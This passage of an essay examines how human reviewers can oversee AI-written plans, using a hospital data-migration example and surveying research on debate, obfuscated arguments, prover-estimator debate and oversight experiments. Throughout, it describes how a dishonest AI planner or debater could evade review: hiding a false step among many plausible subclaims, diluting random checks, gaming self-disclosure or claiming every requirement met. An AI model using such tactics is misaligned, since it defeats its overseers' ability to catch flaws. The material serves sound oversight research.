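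In the model, the gap disappears if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the system behaves, even if they observe nothing. Milgrom's buyer has a similar advantage, knowing how salesmen decide what to conceal. A more practical remedy is to tell the training algorithm what evaluators believe about the parts they can't see. This led to the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept suppressing error messages. A successful installation produced the same log with or without suppression, so the evaluator's choices couldn't show which they preferred.

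The evaluators in this work judge things that have already happened. A reviewer of plans sees less, because none of the consequences exist yet.

### Effects that the score leaves out

A reviewer may also read every line of a plan and still give no weight to some of its effects. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a machine that optimizes a score covering only some of the things people care about. More of each thing is better, but all of them compete for limited resources. If the machine settles on a final state, everything missing from the score is at its lowest possible level, because if anything were above that level, the machine could still raise its score by moving resources from it to something the score covers.

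That final state may still be acceptable. In their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad under two conditions. First, any large enough change, in any direction, must be either impossible or make people worse off. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, ensure this. Second, at least one thing the score omits must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. The number of things the score includes doesn't matter, as long as it omits at least one.

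For example, suppose the consultants divide 100 staff-days between keeping to the schedule (*x* days) and checking clinical data (*y* days). The plan's value is ln *x* + ln *y*, so each extra day on a task helps less than the one before, but the head of IT scores only ln *x*. An even split scores 3.9 and has a value of 7.8. With 99 days on the schedule, the score and the value are both 4.60. Raising that to 99.99 days adds only 0.01 to the score but reduces the value to zero, a larger loss than in the whole move from 50 days to 99.

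The theorem describes what happens if optimization continues indefinitely, not how soon the harm starts. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a system that recommends online content, value at first rises with the score, then levels off and falls. The theorem also doesn't cover an omitted effect that the planner can get right without giving up anything else, since the planner has no reason to cut it.

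One remedy in the model is to hold everything outside the score constant, so any gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard for effects that nobody has listed, but a broad rule can cover some of them. For instance, the hospital could require every field of every record to match after the move, without knowing which fields matter to whom. Another remedy is to revise the score at regular intervals. If the score covers whatever people currently care about most, and the machine makes no wasteful sacrifices, small improvements in the score improve the outcome. The hospital could revise its criteria after each department under the staged plan. In the model, however, the person revising the score sees the full state of the world each time, whereas a head of IT who doesn't look at prescriptions will see no reason to add allergies to the criteria.

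### Services that buyers cannot judge

Economists have studied a similar problem in *credence goods*, a term that Darby and Karni (1973) introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* for goods and services whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) note in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer still worries after paying the bill. A buyer can judge a bottle of wine by drinking it, but someone whose car runs well after an expensive repair may never know whether a cheaper one would have worked.

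In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) compared two remedies in an experiment with 936 participants. Under *liability*, the seller has to solve the buyer's problem. Under *verifiability*, the buyer can see which treatment the seller provided, so the seller can't charge for one treatment and deliver another. In theory, either remedy is enough. In the experiment, liability had a crucial effect and verifiability at best a minor one. Letting sellers build a reputation made little difference. They also reported, in a 2009 version, that competition lowered prices but made the market more efficient only when sellers were liable.

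Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, explain why verifiability should work, using a market modelled on that experiment. Four sellers compete for four buyers, each of whom is equally likely to have a big or a small problem. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. A treatment that costs the seller 6 solves either problem, while one that costs 2 solves only the small one. With no safeguards, sellers should always give the cheap treatment, and buyers and sellers together should earn 12. With verifiability, a seller who charges 7 for the expensive treatment and 3 for the cheap one makes a profit of 1 on either, so has no reason to cheat. Buyers who understand this will choose that seller, and total earnings should rise to 24.

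Buyers therefore have to work out a seller's incentives from the difference between price and cost. When Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1 agents play both roles over 16 rounds, the buyers looked at whether prices were low, not at what they would tempt a seller to do. Markets with verifiability did no better than unregulated ones. In Erlei's earlier experiments, reported in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), liability again improved efficiency but verifiability didn't.

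For the hospital, verifiability would mean confirming that the consultants used the tool named in the plan and ran the checks they promised. This is worth doing, but it doesn't show that the tool suited the job. Liability would mean that the consultants pay for any harm, which gives them a reason to look for problems the head of IT would miss. But liability is harder to enforce outside the laboratory. In the experiment, the rules forced sellers to solve the problem, and in the repeated markets buyers found out after every round what they had earned. A hospital would have to notice an allergic reaction, trace it to the migration and prove that the consultants were at fault.

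Erlei also tested a way to make the planner's incentives visible. Human sellers could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective, such as maximizing their own profit or the total gains of buyer and seller. Efficiency rose sharply when buyers could see which objective each seller had chosen. The disclosure was reliable in that experiment, but if reviewers learn a planner's objective only from the planner, the planner can use the disclosure itself to win approval.

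### Adding specialist reviewers

The hospital could also ask a pharmacist to read the plans. This should help with effects entirely within pharmacy, such as those of taking the dispensing system offline for a weekend. The missing allergies are harder to catch. A pharmacist knows that a missing allergy can kill a patient and that doctors often type allergies as free text, but may assume that any conversion tool copies text. The head of IT may know that this tool reads only coded fields, but may assume that doctors pick allergies from the menu. Both can read the plan carefully and still approve it, because each knows only part of what makes it dangerous.

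Suppose a specialist notices 80% of the flaws within one field. In the allergy example, suppose the head of IT mentions the tool's limitation half the time, the pharmacist mentions free text half the time, and someone connects the two facts in 80% of the cases where both come up. The panel then catches the flaw 20% of the time if its members discuss the plan together, and never if they send in separate scores. These percentages are invented, but they show why a specialist's record within one field may be a poor guide to how often a panel catches flaws that span two. Covering every pair of fields also gets harder as a panel grows, since six fields make 15 pairs and ten make 45.

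How the hospital combines its reviewers' opinions matters too. If nine reviewers give the switch-over plan 85 and a pharmacist who has spotted the problem gives it 20, the plan averages 78.5, still higher than the staged plan's 75. Giving every specialist a veto would stop the switch-over plan. But if each of ten specialists wrongly rejects 5% of sound plans, independently of the others, the panel will reject about 40% of sound plans.

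Adding specialists also doesn't avoid the problem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which applies even if only one thing is omitted. Each specialist leaves the planner one fewer thing it can neglect without penalty, but a planner under strong selection pressure will cut back on whatever remains, which may well be an effect that no single specialist is responsible for. Reviewers might do better to trace one patient's allergy from where the doctor enters it to where the pharmacist reads it, with both specialists present. A trial move of real records could reveal the loss even if nobody had predicted it, provided that someone compares the free text.

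## When dividing a plan into steps makes it easier to check

The switch-over plan depends on one large claim, that the tool will convert the hospital's records correctly. The head of IT can't judge that from a desk, but could judge some of its parts: that the tool reads every field in the old system, that the new system has a place for each field, and that the tool puts each value in the right place. A technician can settle the first in minutes by reading the tool's manual, which lists only coded fields. The large claim is true only if all three parts are, so finding one false part is enough to reject it without checking the other two.

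Dividing a plan into steps can help a reviewer who knows less than the planner, because small claims are easier to judge than large ones and a single false claim can be enough to ruin a plan. But the reviewer still has to find the false claim, which is much harder among hundreds of claims than among three.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that a second AI system could show the reviewer where to look. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The system that a human judge decides made the most useful true statement wins, and the other loses. In their example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge needs only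 the point that the other side can't answer, rather than a full list of the pros and cons of each place.

A debate therefore follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues use a counting problem to show how short the path can be. One debater states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong. The opponent names that half, the first debater divides it again, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Each round halves what is in dispute, so debaters could narrow a 40-step plan to one disputed step in six rounds, and a million-step plan in 20.

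*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how dividing a problem into steps might work for software. One system writes a large change to a program, and another objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The argument narrows to one call to a library, then to whether the library's documentation matches the version the company runs. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the change.

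In theory, debate greatly extends what a limited judge can check. A judge restricted to fast calculations can verify answers to problems in the class NP by reading a short proof. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge needs to inspect only a logarithmic number of bits of the debate.

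Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The scheme also relies on a claim about people, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and on evidence that debaters can't fake. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin.

### Errors that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on trials in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to prevent these. One trick was to make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. Under the new rules for AI debaters, the opponent can question a copy of the debater that was saved earlier in the debate and has no access to the later argument.

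They had no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater divides a question into so many plausible subclaims that neither side can find the false one, though both know it exists. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test shows that it has factors, but finding them is far harder. To deny that it has any, a dishonest debater can pick a number *X* and claim that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and will have the same problem when the dishonest debater divides either claim again.

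A judge might learn to distrust that argument, because factoring is known to be hard, but the arguments about physics were more difficult to recognize. Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct them. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and would support the answer if the judge accepted it. After doing this many times, a debater with a wrong answer has probably made several false subclaims, without needing to know which ones they are.

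Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for comparison, less than half of the argument tree took about 30 claims. At the ends of the branches, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably more certainty than a judge could be expected to have.

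The consultants could do this to the hospital without meaning to. Suppose they replace their claim about the tool with 600 claims, one for each type of field, and each takes an afternoon to check. The head of IT has heard from other hospitals that such tools always lose something, so at least one of the 600 is almost certainly false. But any claim the head of IT picks will probably be true, and the consultants will look more reliable after every check. The plan would then be harder to reject than it was with one sweeping claim.

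Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if checking parts of it at random would expose a flaw. The argument must either be short or hold up unless many of its steps are false.

### The arithmetic of long plans

Random checks find isolated errors less often than reviewers may expect. If one step in a 40-step plan is false, a reviewer who checks eight steps at random has a 20% chance of checking the false one. For a 90% chance, the reviewer would have to check 36 steps. If five steps are false, eight checks find at least one of them 69% of the time. Random checks are therefore fairly good at catching a careless planner but poor at catching a single error.

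A planner can make a false step harder to find by splitting the other steps. If one step in a 40-step plan is false, eight random checks find it 20% of the time. Splitting each of the 39 sound steps in two lowers this to about 10%, although the work is the same. Reviewers can limit this effect by choosing which steps to check according to how much harm each could do, but someone other than the planner has to estimate the harm.

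A plan can be unreliable even when each of its steps is fairly reliable. If n equally reliable steps must all succeed and their failures are independent, the plan's chance of success is the reliability of one step raised to the power of n.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

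If a plan has 40 steps that fail independently, it succeeds about 45% of the time when each step is 98% reliable and about 67% of the time when each is 99% reliable. Few reviewers could tell a 98% reliable step from a 99% reliable one by reading, and testing takes many trials, since a 98% reliable step has a 13% chance of passing a hundred trials without a failure. The plan's chance of success also depends on whether its steps fail together. If each of the 40 steps is 99% reliable, the plan succeeds 99% of the time when the steps only ever fail all at once, and 60% of the time when no two ever fail together.

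Steps that are sound on their own can also be harmful in combination. For example, one step might have staff wipe the old servers in the second week, while another has them use the records on those servers to correct errors found during the first month. A 40-step plan contains 780 pairs of steps. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of clashing, the chance of at least one clash would be 54%.

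A reviewer can also approve every step on the list without noticing that one is missing. Theoretical work on debate handles this problem by assumption. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) assumes a "one-step aggregator", a procedure that returns the right answer to a problem when given the right answers to its parts. A debater who proposes a division that this procedure rejects loses immediately. For the prime numbers the procedure is addition, but hospitals have no such procedure for migration plans, so someone must also judge whether the 40 steps add up to a safe migration. Barnes and Christiano added a question of this kind to every round of their debates, so that a debater could accept all the opponent's subclaims and still dispute the conclusion.

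### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a response to obfuscated arguments in 2025. Their idea was to stop requiring the honest side to find the flaw. One AI system, the *prover*, defends an answer, much as a planner defends a plan. Another, the *estimator*, only has to say how doubtful each part is. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes.
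2. The prover divides the question into a few subclaims and says whether the estimator's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply that its last probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points. If they imply the opposite, the prover loses points.
4. The prover picks one subclaim to examine next, and both sides repeat steps 2 and 3 for that subclaim, with more points at stake each time.
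5. In the last round, a human judges one small claim, and the estimator's probability for it is scored against the human's verdict.

In earlier versions of debate, the opponent chose which subclaim to pursue and lost if it chose a true one. Here, an estimator gives each subclaim a probability and the prover chooses which to pursue. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, neither side knows which, and the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so a prover who also can't find the flaw has almost nothing to gain.

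The drawback is that an estimator can cast the same slight doubt on every part of a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε* and however the errors coincide,

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) \le \varepsilon \text{ for each subclaim} \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{wrong verdict}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

When *ρ* is smaller, slight doubt about the parts casts less doubt on the whole. In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. A 25% chance of error in each could therefore be enough, so *ρ* is 4.

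For a plan, this means that tiny changes in the probabilities of many steps must not change the verdict. If all 40 steps have to succeed, *ρ* is 40, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 40% chance that the plan fails. If a plan needs only one of three backups to work, *ρ* for that part is 1. The staged plan is fairly stable, since staff can return one department to the old system while the others carry on. The switch-over plan isn't, because losing one type of field can make the whole weekend a failure.

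Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if a prover has a stable argument and knows the right answer to every subclaim, it can guarantee itself a certain average score by being honest, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that a dishonest prover can't do as well. For any prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that holds the prover's average score to roughly that guaranteed amount times the share of questions it answers correctly. This second result holds even for unstable arguments. Sound arguments that are unstable lose along with unsound ones, so stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety.

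Defining stability with conditional probabilities caused an error in the 2025 version's main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the 2026 version, found the error and corrected it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

Several limits remain. The bound on the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so the prover has to group 40 steps instead of presenting them all at once. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do about systematic errors by the human judge. For example, a head of IT who misjudges free text will also misjudge it in the last round. Their results are theoretical, and the researchers call for experiments in training language models this way.

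The method also helps least with plans in which every step must succeed. If an opponent picks subclaims at random, with ten subclaims at each of three levels, it takes about 1,000 debates to catch a single flaw. Prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after on the order of *ρ*³ debates, or 64 if *ρ* is 4. But if a single false subclaim among the ten makes the argument fail, *ρ* is 10 and the advantage disappears. Mathematical arguments have this form, and for them Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

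### Experiments with human judges

Experiments on debate with human judges have mostly tested a simpler setup, in which judges read or take part in a whole debate between two answers. The researchers compare these judges' accuracy with that of judges who hear a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. This comparison shows whether an opponent helps expose errors, but it provides less evidence about the value of dividing an argument into steps.

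In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text they couldn't read in full. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Most of their debaters were members of New York University's debate team, and the questions were about science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that judges knew they were genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with one adviser. With one adviser, 52% of the errors occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 was the debater and adviser, debate had no advantage.

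*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find an advantage with AI debaters on similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with one adviser and 60% unaided. Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguments were by generating up to 16 versions of each and keeping the most persuasive. With AI judges, greater persuasiveness made verdicts more accurate in debates but less accurate with one adviser. A persuasive planner may therefore be less dangerous when it faces an equally persuasive opponent. But the judges could rely on a tool that marked quotations as verified, and Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases like this. Without the tool, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

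More recent experiments used questions about the real world. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. The AI systems received reference sources and cited them. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with a single AI adviser it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the single adviser argued against a person's correct first answer, the person kept that answer only 49% of the time.

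In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no source text that the judges lacked, so the judges had no verified quotations to rely on. The debates covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with one adviser. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues caution that their questions required specialist knowledge but no reasoning over many steps, which a long plan does require.

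| Experiment | Evidence for judges | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Certified quotations | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations marked as verified | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations of reference sources | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments only | 49% | 58% |

The difference in accuracy between debate and a single adviser was 9 or 10 points in all four experiments. Judges were much more accurate overall when they could trust the quotations, but verification may not be the only reason, because the questions and the judges also differed. Guessing between two answers is right 50% of the time, so a reviewer who is right 58% of the time offers little protection against a bad plan.

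A critic may help a reviewer even without a full debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had AI judges decide whether a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles were correct. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The critic was no better than the judge in the other two, where the judge did much less checking after hearing from a critic. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

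### Who should divide the plan

The hospital can get some of this benefit by dividing the plan into steps itself. Before reading any plan, its staff could list the stages a patient's record goes through, from referral to prescription, and require every bidder to explain what happens at each stage. The consultants then couldn't leave out a stage or bury it among 600 others. The head of IT could also choose which steps to test only after the plans are in.

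Each step also needs a test that it could fail. For example, "Staff verify data quality" becomes checkable when rewritten as "500 dermatology records match in every field, including free text." The evidence for different steps should come from different sources, because if 40 steps all rely on the manufacturer's manual, one error in the manual could invalidate all of them. Repeating the same module, as some building projects do, gives reviewers a record of its past performance but also repeats any flaw in it.

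Someone also has to check that the steps are complete and work together, for example by doing a trial move of real records. Without this check, a neat list of steps may lead reviewers to rely on the plan more than they should.

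## Experiments in which people look for errors in AI plans

People can trust a neat list of steps even when one of the steps is bound to fail. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI assistant on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model much weaker than those of 2026. It wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation, turning each main step into one action. About half the participants could only read the plan, while the rest could add, delete, split or reword steps before the assistant carried it out.

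Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5 and called a participant's trust calibrated if they trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted one graded lower. Three of the original plans had flaws that the model itself had produced. Each percentage in the table combines participants who later supervised the assistant's actions with those who didn't.

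| Task | Grade of original plan | Calibrated trust, reading only | Calibrated trust, editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 16% | 20% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 16% | 18% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 6% | 8% |
| Change an alarm | 5 | 95% | 85% |
| Book flights | 5 | 86% | 86% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 80% |

People who could only read the plans trusted 87% of the flawed ones and 87% of the sound ones. On average, their trust gave no indication of which plans had flaws, so their high rate of trust in sound plans is not evidence that they judged those plans well.

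The clearest case is the currency plan, which put the two transactions the customer wanted into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it left one transaction out, and the task failed every time unless someone edited the plan. The tutorial had explained the one-action rule, and the editing screen had a button for splitting a step, but only 10 to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result. One participant wrote that they had mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine".

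Editing also damaged correct plans, so letting reviewers edit plans helps little if they can't tell which ones need correcting. The alarm plan's average grade fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one editing group and 4.8 in the other, and the assistant then set the alarm correctly less often.

The plans' grades only roughly predicted how often they would succeed. The credit card plan got a 3, yet the assistant carried it out correctly 78% of the time without supervision. Someone who trusted that plan therefore counted as miscalibrated even though it usually worked. The Japan plan got a 5 but succeeded only 6% of the time. It usually failed because the assistant chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people supervised each action, the Japan plan succeeded about 23% of the time, so some of them caught an error during execution that nobody could have found in the plan.

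The experiment can't show whether higher stakes make reviewers more careful, because all three riskier tasks had flawed plans and all three safer ones had sound plans. The payments were also simulated, and participants earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan and each correct result.

### Asking what a plan takes for granted

One remedy for people approving plans too readily is to make them stop and think first, using what psychologists call a *cognitive forcing* prompt. Doctors and pilots use checklists for the same purpose, and some doctors must name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

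Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried two such prompts on AI plans. In their online experiment, 214 people reviewed plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts that followed from them. GPT-4o had written both in advance, so everyone saw the same text. The first task was a short warm-up without errors. The other four plans had six steps each, and the researchers had planted one error in three of them:

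- a wrong step in a plan for analysing reviews of an app
- a missing step in a plan for reorganizing the minutes of a council meeting
- irrelevant extra steps in a plan for summarizing a news article

The remaining plan, for a persuasive essay, was sound. Each draft repeated its plan's error, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, responded to a prompt, rated them again and wrote feedback. In the "assumptions" group, 45 people chose at least one step and said what the AI must have assumed when writing it. In the "what if" group, 50 people picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. Another 59 people did both exercises, and 60 only clicked a button to proceed. Ghosh and colleagues counted feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error, or found no error where there was none, and as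 overreliant if it accepted flawed work.

The assumptions group had the highest accuracy, followed by the group that did both exercises, the group with no prompt and the "what if" group. The assumptions group also had the lowest rate of overreliance, and the "what if" group had the highest. The differences between these two groups were statistically significant for accuracy (p = 0.04) and overreliance (p = 0.008). Judging by the test statistics, the gap was at most about 13 percentage points for accuracy and 20 for overreliance.

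The experiment is good evidence that asking about assumptions works better than asking "what if", but weaker evidence that it works better than asking nothing, because no group differed significantly from the people who had no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the assumptions prompt most effectively reduced overreliance.

An appendix reports accuracy in the reverse order of the main results. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it gives 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the "what if" prompt. It also shows people doing better on the flawed plans, whereas the main results show them doing worse. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Accuracy would then be 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, in the same order as the main results.

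Asking about assumptions might help more than asking the other question because each assumption belongs to a particular step, which Ghosh and colleagues argue makes assumptions easier to work with. A person can look at that step, ask what it takes for granted and compare the answer with the task. One interviewee in a companion study of 12 people had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. When asked about assumptions, they went back to one step and realized that it relied on information missing from the source material.

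The "what if" question requires more imagination, since a person has to picture a change and follow its effects through the later steps. Many interviewees instead took it as a cue to reread the plan and check whether it was logical. The question may also have been poorly suited to finding errors, because imagining that a step fails shows how much depends on that step, but not whether it is correct. People also can't pick a step as the most critical one if it is missing from the plan.

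The wording of the prompts could also explain part of the difference. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice answers about the assumptions behind each step, whereas the "what if" questions came from a template. The assumptions group may have benefited as much from reading specific suggestions as from thinking about assumptions.

This matters if the planner supplies the suggestions. If the consultants were asked to list their assumptions, they could mention that staff will be available on Saturday and leave out the assumption that every allergy is in a coded field, so someone else should write the prompt.

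Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which prompt to use. Ghosh and colleagues report that people rated "what if" as more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but not significantly so. Of the 12 interviewees, six preferred assumptions and four preferred "what if". In the online experiment, people most clearly preferred doing both exercises, which they rated as more helpful than either prompt alone, but doing both didn't make them significantly more accurate.

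The study also can't show which kinds of flaw are hardest to spot, because each kind of planted error appeared in a different task, with different source material and a draft of a different length. Ghosh and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to compare types of error and make no claims about how they compare. It remains unknown whether reviewers miss absent steps more often than wrong ones, or whether padding hides a flaw.

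### Reasonable steps and wrong answers

People can also inspect what an AI system did at each step, if the system keeps a record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows a web-browsing AI agent's plan, a description of every action, and screenshots. The errors came from the agent's real attempts at the tasks.

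In the first study, people supervised several tasks at once. In one, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed this, and none of them got the correct answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

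The record was long and repetitive, and most participants complained about it. Writing an assumption down is therefore not enough if the reviewer has to find it among dozens of routine entries. If the switch-over plan stated on page 50 of an appendix that the tool converts only coded fields, the head of IT might still not know.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written summary with links to evidence, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct.

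| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Half of the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, since it can show that the agent visited the right sites in a sensible order, but not that it misread a price on one of them. Reviewers of the hospital's plans could make the same mistake, because "extract, convert, load, verify" is a reasonable sequence even if the conversion drops allergy records.

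These percentages are tentative. Each display had its own three questions, only two of which had wrong answers, so the flowchart may have done poorly because its questions were harder. Participants also disliked not being able to see the process at all. They went back to the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the summary.

The third study tested a new interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record. Twelve new participants judged some answers with it and others with the original interface. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the original, too small a difference to mean much with so few people. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the original, though the data are also compatible with no time saved. Among participants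 who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new interface and 3.6 with the original.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green check marks contributed to this false confidence. The interface put one beside every requirement that the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong. A planner could gain approval just by reporting that it had met every requirement. In the hospital's case, a check mark beside "allergies transferred" is useful only if it comes from someone who compared the records.

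This interface listed assumptions for people to read, whereas Ghosh and colleagues made people answer a question about them. Having to answer may keep reviewers from skimming, but no experiment has directly compared the two approaches. Neither clearly improved accuracy over the ordinary way of showing the work.

### Silent defects and visible failures

The allergy problem in the switch-over plan is a *silent defect*, one that produces no warning. A *visible failure* does produce one, such as the error message when a conversion tool stops. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied both kinds in computer code. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that passed the automatic checks, and in two it had a defect that made the checks fail, with a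 comment explaining the problem. The instructions included a warning that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they failed to fix a defect as when they fixed one. Time was a better clue, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

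The experiment has no matching rate for visible failures, because participants had to make the checks pass before handing in their code. It therefore doesn't measure how much a warning improves detection. It does suggest that the effect of a warning fades quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it could easily be a fluke.

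People did some checking beyond what the software required in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain most of the missed defects. But in 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. People tested something specific to the task's requirements in 40 cases and produced evidence of the defect in 35. They recognized the defect in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

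Reviewers can check a step in practice only if they think of the right check, and a generic one is not enough. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Neither the supplied example nor a sensible test with a cancelled charge would reveal the defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the total should be zero.

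Some of that skill may be learnable. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards, though they did extra checks about equally often. Their later checks were better targeted, but practice alone could have produced the same improvement. Expertise also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

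Plans are harder to check than code in one respect, because a reviewer can run code. Until someone tries part of a plan, none of its defects can cause a visible failure. Even a trial move of the hospital's records would not reveal the allergy problem if staff only counted the records in both systems. The totals would match, and the head of IT might approve the switch-over plan with more confidence than before.

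### What the experiments varied and where the errors came from

| Experiment | Features it touches | Main difficulty in judging their effect |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Checkable steps | Riskier tasks always had flawed plans |
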